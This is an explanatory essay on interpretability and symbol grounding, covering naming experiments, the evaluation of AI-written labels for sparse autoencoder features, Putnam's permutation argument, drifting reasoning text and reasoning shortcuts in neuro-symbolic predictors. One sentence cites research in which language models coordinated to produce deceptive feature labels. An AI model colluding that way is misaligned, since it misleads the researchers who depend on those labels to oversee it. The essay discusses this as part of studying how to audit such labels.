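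Another reader went further and imagined a billion-node diagram in which every node had an accurate description a few paragraphs long. It would still overwhelm us. If safely trusting a large model with critical decisions took 1,000 units of work, this reader guessed, converting the network into such a diagram would complete between one and five of them. The same reader thinks the diagram would be more interpretable than the network.

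A different kind of reply is that we can understand how a system computes without knowing what its symbols mean. If researchers discovered that a neural network was performing standard probabilistic inference on an enormous diagram, they would rightly consider this a huge advance, even if they could not interpret any of the nodes. Someone who builds a system on such a diagram knows from the start how it computes. In the pavement example, we know without any names that X2 and X3 are rival explanations of X4, and that X1 can affect X4 only through them. We could also recognise familiar mathematics, such as a Fourier transform, in a program without knowing what its variables represented.

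There seems to be little reason to leave out the diagram's inference procedure when comparing it with the network, since people who use such diagrams have that procedure. Without it, both are circuits in which each part depends on only some of the others, and neither has an obvious advantage. Wentworth's conclusion depends on the claim that interpretation consists only of connecting the inside of a system with the outside. Most people would probably say that it also includes knowing how the parts work together, in which case the diagram is easier to interpret than the network even before anyone labels its parts.

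A researcher in probabilistic programming, where people write statistical models as computer programs, made a related distinction between a model whose structure we can understand and one whose names we can understand. The researcher argued that large, legible models already exist, such as the Unity game engine (a model of the physical world), Pixar's RenderMan (a model of how light forms images) and GLEAMviz, which simulates the spread of epidemics. Perhaps no single person understands any of them completely, but teams can build, inspect and correct them.

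These examples refute the idea that any useful model must be opaque. However, people wrote all three, and the researcher admitted that program synthesis, in which computers write such programs from data, was still at an early stage. The learned examples in the discussion were much smaller. One modelled handwritten characters and another described trends and cycles in a series of measurements, and both combined building blocks that people had designed to be meaningful. Byrnes did not object to those, but was thinking of a model of the whole world, which would contain everything from the usual colour of tyres to hints about when a certain inequality might help with a mathematical proof. It isn't clear who would name the rules of thumb that a great physicist uses, or what the names would be.

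The thought experiment therefore supports a weaker claim than the one in the post's title. It shows that a symbol's name is no evidence of what the symbol means, and that a learned diagram needs as much naming as a learned network of similar size. It doesn't show that the diagram and the network are equally hard to understand when we also consider their structure.

### What names do for human readers

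All of this assumes that names matter a great deal to the people reading a system, and researchers can test that assumption. The best experiments come from inductive logic programming, a branch of AI in which a computer learns logical rules from examples. These systems sometimes create a symbol that nobody gave them. Researchers call this predicate invention, and *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2020) compares it to a programmer writing a new function to avoid repeating code.

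The standard example is "grandparent". If a system knows only the relations "father" and "mother", it needs four rules, one for each combination (father of the father, father of the mother and so on). It can save itself some repetition by inventing a relation, here called p1:

p(X, Y) if p1(X, Z) and p1(Z, Y)

p1(X, Y) if father(X, Y)

p1(X, Y) if mother(X, Y)

We can see that p1 means "parent" and p means "grandparent", but the system works without either word. The invented relation removes more rules for great-grandparents than for grandparents, reducing eight to three.

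Schmid, Zeller and colleagues (2017), in *How does predicate invention affect human comprehensibility?*, tested how well people understand such programs. They defined a program's comprehensibility as how accurately people can apply it to new cases after studying it briefly. The participants were 78 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück, all of whom had taken at least one course in the logic programming language Prolog. Each student worked on four programs, for "grandfather", "grandparent", "great-grandparent" and "ancestor". Every program was named p, and students answered seven questions about each one, such as whether p held between Bill and Bob. Some students saw "father" and "mother" in the rules, with an ordinary family tree, while the others saw q1 and q2, with an abstract tree.

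The students who saw the familiar names did better on average on all four programs, but the difference was statistically significant only for "grandfather", at about one and a half questions out of seven (p = 0.03). For "great-grandparent" it was about one question and just short of significance. One significant result out of four is not strong evidence. The benefit of names on the grandfather program also depended on whether the rules included the invented relation. The anonymous version replaced the family tree as well, so some of the benefit may have come from thinking about a family rather than from the two names in the rules.

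There was a much clearer difference between students who could work out what p meant and those who could not. The table gives their average scores out of seven, with the number of students in brackets.

| Program | Named p correctly | Named p incorrectly | Gave no name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 6.68 (28) | 5.15 (46) | 4.75 (4) |
| Grandparent | 6.56 (50) | 5.04 (23) | 3.40 (5) |
| Great-grandparent | 6.76 (54) | 5.78 (18) | 3.00 (6) |
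| Ancestor | 5.75 (32) | 3.08 (39) | 2.86 (7) |

Students who understood a program would have found it easier both to name it and to answer the questions, so we can't tell from the table alone whether finding the right name helps people to understand a program. Schmid and colleagues also asked some students to think of a name before the questions and others afterwards. Naming first did not help in general, which suggests that the name is more often a result of understanding than a cause of it.

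Expertise also matters. In a pilot study with 16 computer science students at Imperial College London, 13 answered every question correctly, and most could name the programs whether they had seen "father" and "mother" or q1 and q2. About a third made notes on their question sheets, and some of them wrote names next to the anonymous relations before answering, without being told to. Skilled readers apparently supply missing labels themselves, at least for a familiar relation such as "parent".

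When people got the names wrong, their answers tended to be too specific or too general. Some called the grandparent relation "grandson" or "grandfather", while a typical wrong answer for the ancestor relation was "related". One student used no family words and wrote that X and Y "are connected via an internode". This describes the abstract tree well. Anyone who thought of p this way could answer all seven questions, because the test measures whether people can follow the rules, which does not require knowing what the rules are about.

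In a later experiment, the same group disguised the grandparent problem as made-up chemistry, so that nobody could rely on what they knew about families. Of 22 students who tried to find the rule from examples, only one succeeded. The other 21 scored an average of 1.76 on a set of questions like those in the first experiment. After they saw the rules that a computer had learned from the same examples, they averaged 5.24. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, but 21 other students who saw the rules straight away averaged 4.33. This is good evidence for the defenders of symbolic systems, since people could use the rules without a familiar concept to attach them to, although there were only a handful of rules.

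Research on ordinary computer code supports this. *Identifier Name Similarities* (2025) cites experiments in which programmers took longer to understand shorter names, and descriptive compound names improved their comprehension. This may be because a good name saves the reader from having to work out what the code does. But a reader who trusts the name without checking the code won't notice when the name is wrong.

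### Labels that language models write

One obvious way to fill in missing names is to have a language model write them. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025) does this for unnamed relations in logic programs. Researchers already do the same for neural networks on a far larger scale. A sparse autoencoder, the tool that extracts features from a network, typically has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, according to *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Researchers usually check about a hundred of them by hand, and language models label the rest.

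In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, a language model reads up to ten of the texts that most strongly activate a feature, plus five from each quarter of the feature's range of activity, and describes in one sentence what they have in common. It reads weaker examples too because a label based only on the strongest ones can be badly wrong, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature shows. A second language model then uses that sentence to predict which new texts activate the feature. The two models also swap roles, so each tests the other's labels. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the same model writes a label of at most 20 words and then grades it.

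There are three common tests. In a simulation test, the scoring model predicts how active the feature will be at each word, and the score is the correlation with the real activity. In the other two, which *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) also uses, the scoring model answers yes or no. A detection test asks whether a text activates the feature at all, and a fuzzing test highlights some words in a text and asks whether those are the ones responsible. Researchers often score the yes-or-no tests by balanced accuracy, for which guessing gives 0.5:

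balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of correct cases accepted + share of incorrect cases rejected)

The result depends heavily on the choice of incorrect cases. Suppose a feature responds only to bicycles, but its label is "vehicles". A detection test uses ten texts about bicycles and ten random texts, one of which mentions a bus. The scoring model accepts all ten bicycle texts and rejects nine of the random ones, so the label scores ½ × (1 + 0.9) = 0.95. If the random texts are replaced with ten that are more similar to the bicycle texts, and eight of these mention cars or trains, the same label scores ½ × (1 + 0.2) = 0.6, not much better than guessing. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* includes a harder test of this kind, with texts that activate a similar feature but not the one in question.

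Some tests can also be passed without reading the label. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing tests of 500 randomly chosen GPT-2 features, stored on Neuronpedia, a public website of network features and their labels. The website cuts each active example to 17 tokens (words or pieces of words) around the point where the feature is most active, so that point is nearly always the ninth token. In the inactive examples, the highlighting almost never includes the ninth token. Answering yes whenever the ninth token is highlighted, without looking at the label, gives a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels.

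Neuronpedia does not store the highlighting, so Chen reconstructed it from the website's code. If the highlighted positions in the inactive examples were random instead, the rule would score 0.880, no longer clearly ahead of the language models. But another rule, which only counts the highlighted tokens, scores 0.969 wherever they are. So it is fairly safe to say that a rule can score very high on this test without reading a label.

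The language models don't appear to have relied on the ninth-token rule, since they rarely made the same mistake in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer (16 for each scoring model). The labels also contain some information about the features. Chen ran a simulation test on texts cut at random points, which removes the clue. With the real labels, the predictions of a commercial model called Jev had an average correlation of 0.331 with the features' activity, compared with 0.013 when Chen shuffled the labels among the features. For a smaller open model, the correlations were 0.194 with the real labels and 0.019 with the shuffled ones. Even a correlation of 0.331 leaves most of a feature's behaviour unpredicted, though some of that shortfall may be due to the scoring model rather than the label.

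A label can do well on one test and badly on another. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) had a language model write new texts from a feature's label and checked whether they activated the feature. It also tested whether real texts containing the labelled concept activated the feature, whether anything else did, and whether turning the feature up made the network write more about the concept. One feature responded to the expression "under someone's belt", as in having experience, but its label was just "belt". The label did well on real texts, presumably because the texts that activated the feature contained the word. But a model asked to write about belts will mostly write about clothing, and those texts did not reliably activate the feature.

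Puri and colleagues also looked at the tenth of labels with the best simulation scores in a set for Llama 3.1 8B. These labels did only slightly better than average on the first two of the team's own tests, and their features were more likely to also respond to unrelated things. Results also depend on which model is the judge. The cheaper GPT-4o mini agreed with GPT-4o 79% of the time when GPT-4o found a concept clearly present in a text, but only 45% of the time when GPT-4o found it partly present.

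Some of the mismatches are extreme. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) shows eight features whose labels scored above 0.9, even though none of the new texts that a model wrote to activate them did. For three of the eight, the texts themselves may have caused the failure, because they started with the phrase that was supposed to activate the feature. Other features responded reliably to new texts and seemed to make sense to the researchers, but their labels scored 0.6 or less.

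The tests don't provide a single figure for how often these labels are wrong. A balanced accuracy of 0.838 means that about one in six judgements made using the labels was wrong, which doesn't tell us how many of the labels were. The error rate also depends on how strict the test is. For example, *From Input to Output* (2026) passes a label only if it scores at least 0.8 both for covering the cases that activate the feature and for excluding near misses, whereas averaging the two would let a high score on one make up for a low score on the other. The labels also can't be checked against correct answers, because nobody knows the true meaning of a feature in a real network.

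Kim and colleagues had no correct labels to check against, so they had three different language models label each of 16,384 features from Google's Gemma 2 9B and measured how far the labels agreed. Three models can make the same mistakes, so people also check a sample of features, and the system extends their judgements to similar ones. Kim and colleagues cite research in which language models coordinated to produce deceptive labels. If that happened here, agreement between the models would not show that the labels were correct.

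Their categories of failure are useful because a bad score can have different causes. Sometimes the labelling model has missed an obvious pattern, such as a shared word ending or topic, and a better label would solve the problem. Sometimes the texts that activate a feature have nothing in common, so no label would be right. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) describes a way to test whether the texts have something in common without using a label. A scoring model is given several texts and has to pick out the one that does not activate the feature. If it succeeds, the others probably do have something in common, even if nobody has described it.

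The most awkward case is a concept split arbitrarily between two features. Two of the Gemma features respond to words that start with "sta". If nothing meaningful separates the words that activate one from the words that activate the other, then the label "words that start with 'sta'" accurately describes everything either feature responds to, and it would look correct to anyone who checked it against either feature's examples. But someone who relied on the label would expect the feature to be active on all such words, and it would be inactive on some of them.

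## How a symbol gets its meaning, and how that can differ from ours

A symbol's label can be wrong only if the symbol means something apart from that label, and it is not obvious how a machine's symbol could. The psychologist Stevan Harnad illustrated this difficulty in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) with the example of someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in other Chinese words. Every definition leads to more unknown words, so the learner never finds out what any of them means.

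Someone who already speaks one language might just be able to work out another from its symbols alone. Codebreakers have deciphered ancient scripts, but Harnad points out that they knew a first language and a good deal about the world. Someone with no first language could not work out what any of the symbols meant. Harnad thought a purely symbolic program was in that position, because it combines symbols only according to their shapes. When we interpret those symbols, the meanings are in our heads rather than in the program.

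The philosopher John Searle had made a similar argument in 1980. He imagined answering questions in Chinese by following rules about the shapes of the characters, without understanding a word. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that Searle's criticism also covers neural networks, whereas Harnad's covers only symbolic systems. Harnad even thought that neural networks could be part of the solution.

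That solution has three layers. The lowest consists of icons, which are internal copies of the shapes that objects cast on the senses. Icons are enough to tell two horses apart, or to judge how alike they are, but not to recognise something as a horse. For that, the system needs a detector that keeps only the features that distinguish horses from whatever it might confuse with them. A neural network could learn those features from examples, and the word "horse" is then a name for what the detector picks out. In the top layer, the system combines names it has already grounded:

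zebra = horse & stripes

Somebody who had learned to recognise horses and stripes could identify a zebra without ever having seen one, if told that a zebra is a horse with stripes. The word "zebra" then gets its grounding from "horse" and "stripes".

If "zebra" is defined as "horse & stripes", it would inherit any mistakes in those symbols too. Suppose the system has only had to tell horses from chickens and fish. "Has four legs" would be a good test for a horse, and "horse & stripes" would then include tigers. Harnad allows for this to some extent, since he treats the features as provisional, chosen to distinguish the alternatives the system has met so far. He also wants the finished system to discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to. A system that took tigers for zebras would fail that standard, but nobody can test a system on everything.

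Some researchers think Harnad's problem is badly posed. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) argues that Harnad took the idea of a ready-made symbol system from Newell and Simon and then asked how to attach it to the world, when the symbols should have grown out of contact with the world from the start. The same survey discusses a paper by Luc Steels that declared the problem solved. This dispute matters less for explanation, because Harnad asked whether a symbol can mean something to the machine without our help, while someone who wants an explanation needs to know whether the symbol means what they think it means. Even well-grounded symbols could mean something different from what that person thinks.

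### What the pattern among symbols leaves out

Suppose archaeologists find a detailed encyclopaedia of the world in Linear A, a Minoan script that nobody can read. The book is nearly useless until they find a short text in both Linear A and English, which lets them work out the language and read the whole encyclopaedia. The short text contains hardly any facts about the world, but it supplies the link between the words and the things they stand for, which the encyclopaedia's characters and their regular patterns did not supply on their own.

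A short key is enough only because the author was writing about the world we live in. If the encyclopaedia were a random string of characters, we could still invent a key that turned it into true statements, but the key itself would have to contain all the facts.

The pattern does give some evidence of what the words mean. Suppose we suspect that one word means either "rabbit" or "cooked meal", and that another means "fur". If the encyclopaedia nearly always mentions the second word in connection with the first, "rabbit" is the better guess. It might seem that, with a long enough text, we could work out the meaning of every word this way.

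Hilary Putnam's permutation argument shows why a program's stored sentences can't by themselves determine what its symbols refer to. Suppose a tiny world contains only a bus, a cyclist and a lamp post, which a program calls a, b and c. The program stores the sentences M(a), M(b) and F(b, a). The programmer meant M as "is moving" and F as "is following", so the sentences mean that the bus and the cyclist are moving and the cyclist is following the bus. We can reinterpret the symbols by replacing the bus with the cyclist, the cyclist with the lamp post, and the lamp post with the bus throughout.

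| Symbol | Intended reading | Swapped reading |
|---|---|---|
| a | bus | cyclist |
| b | cyclist | lamp post |
| c | lamp post | bus |
| M is true of | bus, cyclist | cyclist, lamp post |
| F is true of | cyclist and bus, in that order | lamp post and cyclist, in that order |

M(a) was true because the bus was one of the things M applied to. It is still true, because a now stands for the cyclist and M now applies to the cyclist. M(c) was false and stays false. More complicated sentences, such as "something that is M is F to something else that is M", also keep their truth values. In general, if s is the swap, a name that stood for x now stands for s(x), and whatever was true of x is now true of s(x), so every sentence keeps its truth value. Three objects can be arranged in six ways, and twenty objects in about 2.4 quintillion.

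On the swapped reading, M no longer means "is moving", and no ordinary word fits its new meaning. We would reject this reading as silly, but none of the program's sentences rules it out. We avoid this problem when deciphering the encyclopaedia by assuming that its author had words for ordinary things like rabbits and fur. That assumption is sensible for a Minoan author but riskier for a machine. The pavement diagram also kept its pattern and went on working without its names, but its meaning was lost.

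The main reply to Putnam is that symbols have causes and effects outside the sentences they occur in. If a radar switches M(a) on when the bus pulls away, and the car brakes as a result, then M(a) is connected to the bus and not to the lamp post. Putnam answered that we could reinterpret the word "cause" in the same way. But the radar responds to the bus whatever we call the connection, and we can check this by stopping the bus and seeing whether M(a) switches off.

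For a machine we can experiment on, this seems a good enough answer to the more bizarre readings, but it leaves some less bizarre ones. A bus is also a large metal object and a source of strong radar echoes. If the system never encounters one of these without the others, its causal contact with the world fits all three readings. For some systems, researchers can count exactly how many such readings remain.

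### Three faults that look alike

A symbol can fail to convey its meaning to a reader in three ways. The examples below come from an imaginary weather system with a camera pointed at a street.

| Fault | Name in the program | What switches the symbol on |
|---|---|---|
| No label | X2 | Rain |
| Wrong label | RAIN | Any wet pavement, including one wetted by a sprinkler |
| Unfamiliar grounding | X9 | Rain in the morning, sprinklers in the afternoon, and freshly washed cars on Sundays |

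X2 is the least worrying because it responds to something everybody has a word for, so the reader only needs to be told the word. RAIN is more dangerous because it seems to need no explanation, but renaming it "wet pavement" solves the problem. Renaming X9 would not help much, and calling it "rain" would also be wrong. A reader would need the whole list or would have to learn a new concept.

These faults are easy to confuse because all three symbols behave the same way on a few rainy mornings. To tell them apart, we need cases where they differ, such as a dry day with a sprinkler running. It is also hard to be sure that a grounding is unfamiliar. If everything on X9's list turned out to produce the same patch of glare in the camera, "glare" would be a good name for X9.

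### Codes that agents invent

X9 is made up, but symbols like it do occur. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) studied two small neural networks that had to invent a code. The Sender gets two pictures of different kinds of thing, with the target identified. It sends one of 100 symbols to the Receiver, which gets the same two pictures in random order and has to pick out the target. Training rewards both networks when the Receiver is right, but doesn't specify what the symbols should mean.

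The two agents learned to play perfectly on new pictures, but their symbols did not need to mean things like "beaver" or "telephone" for them to succeed. When Bouchacourt and Baroni replaced the pictures with random numbers, which depict no objects, the agents still succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

That shows the agents could do the task without concepts, though they might still have used them on real pictures. A second measurement suggests they didn't. For every pair of test pictures, the researchers calculated how similar the two were in the Sender's internal representation, in the Receiver's, and in the output of the image-recognition network that processed the pictures for both agents. The Sender's and Receiver's similarity scores had a correlation of 0.98 with each other, but only 0.33 with the network's. Two pictures of avocados, for example, had a similarity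 of 0.82 in the network's output but −0.27 in the Sender's representation. For a cabin in a field and a telephone, the similarity was 0.02 in the network's output and 0.94 in the Sender's representation.

So the agents communicated very well, but their symbols had drifted away from meanings a person would recognise. The symbols seem to compare the two inputs rather than describe one of them. When the researchers switched which of two noise inputs was the target, the Sender's preferred symbol changed more than 99% of the time. A symbol may mean something like "the one with more of this", where "this" is a low-level property nobody has identified.

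One could object that the game was too easy, because agents can tell two pictures apart without recognizing that one shows a beaver. The researchers also tried a version in which the two agents saw different photographs of the same two kinds of thing, so that details of a particular photograph were no help. Only 19 of 100 training runs succeeded. The best agents scored 83% on the photographs and, a little surprisingly, did better on noise with no content, scoring 87%.

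Such codes also seem to depend on the set-up. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) points out that agents in studies like this one usually get their pictures through a fixed vision network, so the results concern how the code relates to that network's output and show little about how seeing and naming shape each other. In *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (2021), one agent tells another which units to build, and meaning has drifted if the second agent builds something other than what the message originally meant. Pairs that trained on many tasks drifted less. More varied use seems to keep meanings stable, as one would expect if use partly determines them.

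### The same words with different associations

Language models learn our vocabulary rather than inventing their own, so their symbols are words we already know. We can therefore ask whether a model uses them with the same meanings we do.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared people's ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings by the models GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini. Some scales, such as how exciting a word is, had no direct connection to the senses. Others were sensory, such as how much you experience a flower by smelling it, or motor, such as how much you experience it by moving your torso. For each model and scale, the researchers checked whether the model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another.

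| Kind of scale | Comparisons | Comparisons with no evidence that the model agreed less |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | 28 | 16 |
| Sensory | 24 | 4 |
| Motor | 20 | 2 |

If Harnad is right, we would expect this pattern from systems that have read about flowers but never smelled one. The models trained on images as well as text were also closer to people on vision-related scales. But these models are now old, and GPT-4 did much better than the other three. It had no detectable shortfall on any of the seven non-sensorimotor scales or on four of the six sensory ones. Qiu (2025) even reports that human-like conceptual structure can emerge from predicting text alone.

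Abstract words are a harder test because they name things nobody can point at, such as justice. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 newer models a task that psychologists had already given to people, which was to list whatever came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. They sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, inner states and emotions, social matters, and mere word associations. For "art", a painting would belong to the first category and a feeling of awe to the second. For each category, they then checked whether the nouns that drew many answers of that kind from people also drew many from the models.

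The best model's average correlation with people was 0.37, while two groups of people would reach an estimated 0.97 with each other. Models gave more word associations and fewer emotions than people did, and they resembled one another much more than they resembled people. Bigger models were not reliably better. Part of the gap between models and people may come from translation, because the words were originally German and the models got them in English. But a second experiment with different words and categories produced a similar gap, with 0.33 for the best models and 0.91 for people.

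Direct questions gave quite different results. When the models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as how closely a word relates to emotion or to taste and smell, the best model scored 0.76, compared with about 0.89 for people. Larger models did better than smaller ones on this task. So the models seem to have much of the relevant knowledge but don't produce it unprompted as people do.

It isn't clear how much this harms an explanation, because the associations a word brings to mind are only loosely connected to what the word applies to. Two lawyers may have very different associations with "negligence" and still agree about nearly every case. A model's explanation would mislead us if the model applied a word to different cases than we do, but neither study tested whether models do this.

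### Reasoning text that readers cannot follow

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. In some models this text has become rather strange, which makes it hard to read as an explanation. The evaluation group METR found a passage of GPT-5's reasoning in which "Ear illusions" appears on its own line, shortly before "Now final code steps". An earlier OpenAI model, o3, produced "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions".

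Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, attribute this to how such models learn. In supervised training, a model imitates worked solutions, including their wording. In reinforcement learning with verifiable reward, it can write anything and is rewarded only if the final answer is right, so nothing keeps its words tied to their usual meanings. In one of their examples, a model trained by reward writes in ordinary English but mislabels the cost of grooming a dog as the cost of the dog.

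To measure the effect, Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on mathematics problems in both ways. Other models then read each piece of reasoning a tenth at a time, without seeing the question, and tried to guess what answer it was leading to. Reasoning from the reward-trained versions of Llama and Gemma was harder to follow, but Qwen showed virtually no difference. Qwen could solve many of the problems before training and mostly had to learn to stop after answering, whereas the other two had to find new ways of solving them. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift comes with learning something new.

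Each reward-trained Llama or Gemma also had more trouble following its siblings, which started from the same model and trained on the same problems, than the imitation-trained versions had following theirs. This suggests that the reward-trained runs had diverged, so a second copy of a model may not be much use as an interpreter. The difference is less surprising given that the imitation-trained siblings had all copied the same solutions. The test also measures how early a reader can guess the answer, so reasoning in plain English would score badly if it left the decisive step until the end.

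The paper's most worrying claim is a theorem that any limit on drift also limits how much reward a model can earn. Much depends here on what counts as drift. Sullivan and Koller define it as the average, over questions, of a standard measure of how far a model's distribution of texts is from the human one:

drift = sum over all texts of P(text) × ln(P(text) / M(text))

P is the probability that a person would write the text, including the answer, and M is the probability that the model would. Suppose there are only two possible texts, one correct and one incorrect, both in ordinary English, and people write the correct one 90% of the time. A model that writes the incorrect one 1% of the time has a drift of 0.14. If it does so once in a million times, the drift is 1.06, and the drift rises without limit as the model's error rate approaches zero. But the model's reasoning is just as readable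 as before. The theorem correctly shows that a model can't be both better than people and distributed like them, but it doesn't show that better reasoning has to be harder to read. The experiments are better evidence for that claim, but they cover only small models and one set of problems.

Researchers also disagree about how common the problem is in large models. In the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, a post about this kind of text, one commenter argues that words shift their meanings by default when training rewards only the answer, and that developers have probably trained models to write readably when their reasoning stays readable. Another replies that no other company's models, including more capable ones, write as oddly as o3 did, and asks what evidence could count against the first view if unseen training can explain every readable case. The question is fair but hard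 to settle, because outsiders rarely know how a company trained its model. Some of the odd words may also play no part in the reasoning, in which case there is no meaning to find.

Some writing is unfamiliar only because it uses jargon. Users of Anthropic's coding agents call the agents' compressed style "Claudish". According to the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, it makes heavy use of existing technical terms such as "gated on" and "load-bearing". Sullivan and Koller give the example "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist at Waterloo, built a translator for Claudish. A translator works here because the original and the translation describe the same thing, and it is possible to fully explain what the original means.

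### Does communication need shared experience?

Bennett and Maruyama (2021), in *Intensional Artificial Intelligence*, give a more general reason why machines and people might misunderstand each other. In their theory, a sign means whatever it implies for the interpreter's goals. For example, a bell comes to mean something to a hungry animal when the animal learns that it predicts food. Since meaning depends on goals and past experience, they conclude that to communicate with humans, a machine "must have comparable experiences and goals", including something like hunger and pain.

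People can understand a word in much the same way without having had the same experiences. Xu and colleagues cite research finding that people born with limited vision represent and respond to colour concepts much as sighted people do. They learn a great deal about colour by talking to others. If a sighted driver tells a passenger who has been blind from birth that the car stopped because the light was red, the passenger understands the explanation despite never having seen red.

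Bennett and Maruyama can reply that they don't require identical experiences. They say that loosely shared meanings are enough, and mention that people can communicate with dogs. Blind and sighted people share a language, the same kind of body and most of their goals, and differ in one sense, sight. The colour case therefore refutes only the strict version of the theory. But the loose version sets no threshold for how much has to be shared, so even if a dog is similar enough to us, it's hard to know in advance whether a language model is.

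The colour case also shows that the third premise of the argument against transparent symbols is slightly too strict. It requires a symbol's grounding to match the one the hearer has in mind. The driver came to connect "red" with red things through sight, and the passenger through what other people have said, so in that sense their groundings differ. But both use the word for the same lights, and an explanation works only if its symbols pick out the same things for the system and the hearer. They don't when a system's "horse" includes tigers.

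## Right decisions from wrongly grounded symbols

If a system's symbol for "horse" wrongly includes tigers, people will notice as soon as the system calls a tiger a zebra. A wrong grounding is much harder to notice when the system's decisions are still right. This can happen in neuro-symbolic predictors, which researchers build to combine the perception of neural networks with the clarity of rules.

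In a neuro-symbolic predictor, a neural network takes an image and assigns a probability to each concept on a list that people have drawn up and named. Fixed rules then turn the concepts into a decision. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to a red light and 0.2 to a pedestrian in a dashcam image. If the two are independent, the chance that neither is there is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so a rule to stop for either one gives stopping a probability of 0.92. The car stops, and anyone can look up which concept was responsible.

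These systems usually learn from data that contains only the right decision for each image, because marking every pedestrian and traffic light in thousands of images is expensive. Training adjusts the network until the rules produce those decisions. The probability of stopping is the sum of the probabilities of all the concept combinations that lead to a stop. Moving probability from "pedestrian alone" to "red light alone" leaves that sum unchanged, so training doesn't favor the correct combination.

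### A car that reports pedestrians as red lights

Suppose a trained network's "red light" symbol comes on for both red lights and pedestrians, and its "pedestrian" symbol never comes on. Marconato and colleagues imagine moving such a network into an autonomous ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians.

| What is there | Symbol that comes on | Car's decision | Ambulance's decision in an emergency | What the ambulance should do |
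|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | go | go | go |
| Red light | "red light" | stop | go | go |
| Pedestrian | "red light" | stop | go | stop |
| Both | "red light" | stop | go | stop |

All four of the car's decisions are right, so no test of its driving would reveal the fault. But when it stops for a pedestrian at a green light, its explanation is that the light was red. The ambulance drives at pedestrians, although its rules are correct and it applies them correctly.

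Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, point out that explanations from such a system are faithful to its symbolic computation but don't explain how the network produced the symbols. The car did stop because the symbol named "red light" was on, but a passenger who hears this will wrongly believe there was a red light on the road.

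Formal proofs about the car have the same weakness. An engineer could prove that the car always stops when its "pedestrian" symbol is on, and the proof would be valid for this network because the symbol never comes on. Further training may not help either. If engineers add a rule about stop signs, the network may start to classify stop signs as red lights too.

### Counting the shortcuts

Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut. To define it formally, let g be the combination of concepts that is really in the image, and let α(g) be the combination that the network reports. The rules are a function β from combinations to decisions. The remapping α is a reasoning shortcut if it is not the identity, which reports every combination correctly, and

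β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

For the car, g has four possible values. Three of them lead to a stop, and the network can map each of these to any of the three without changing a decision. The fourth, an empty road, has to stay as it is. That makes 3³ × 1¹ = 27 remappings that fit, and 26 of them are shortcuts. In general, M combinations that lead to the same decision multiply the count by Mᴹ, so the count grows very quickly with M.

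The standard small example is XOR, where an image shows two bits and the system has to say whether they differ.

| True bits | Right answer | Reports that give the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | same | 00 or 11 |
| 11 | same | 00 or 11 |
| 01 | different | 01 or 10 |
| 10 | different | 01 or 10 |

Each row has two choices, so 2² × 2² = 16 of the 256 possible remappings fit. One is the identity and the other 15 are shortcuts. For example, a network could report both 00 and 11 as 00, and both 01 and 10 as 01. It would always answer correctly while reporting that the first bit was 0 in every image.

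Most of these shortcuts disappear if the network has to read the two bits separately and in the same way. There are then only four ways to read a bit: correctly, flipped, always as 0 or always as 1. The last two fail because they turn 01 into 00 or 11, so the network would answer "same" for bits that differ. Flipping both bits doesn't change whether they differ, so it is the one shortcut left, and no number of XOR questions will reveal it. If the task is to add the bits instead, flipping fails too, because 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 have different sums.

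A network that reads each object separately can still ground its symbols wrongly. Suppose it learns to read handwritten digits from only two examples, a 4 and a 5 with the sum 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the sum 5. It could read the digits correctly, but it could also read the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. There are ten ways to split 9 into two digits and six ways to split 5, so 60 ways to read the four digits fit these examples, and 59 are wrong.

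### When the data can settle what a symbol means

A million more pictures of a 4 next to a 5, all in different handwriting, would not rule out any of the 60 remappings. Training optimizes the network's score on the decisions, and Marconato and colleagues prove that a network gets the best possible score exactly when its decisions match the right ones. Shortcuts produce the right decisions by definition, so they score as well as the correct grounding however much data there is. In the car example, even data that covers all four combinations leaves 27 remappings.

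New combinations can help, though, and two well-chosen ones are enough to remove all 59 shortcuts. The first is a pair of 5s with the sum 10. The network has to read the 5 correctly, because no other digit gives 10 when doubled, and it then has to read the 4 correctly to get 9. The second is 5 + 3 = 8, which forces the network to read the 3 correctly. With the 3 fixed, the original 3 + 2 = 5 forces it to read the 2 correctly.

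In general, if the count of shortcuts is zero, every network with the best possible score has learned the right concepts. This assumes that each image determines its concepts and each combination of concepts determines one decision. It also assumes that the rules never assign full certainty to a decision when the network divides its confidence between combinations that lead to different decisions. Systems that reason with ordinary probabilities meet this last condition.

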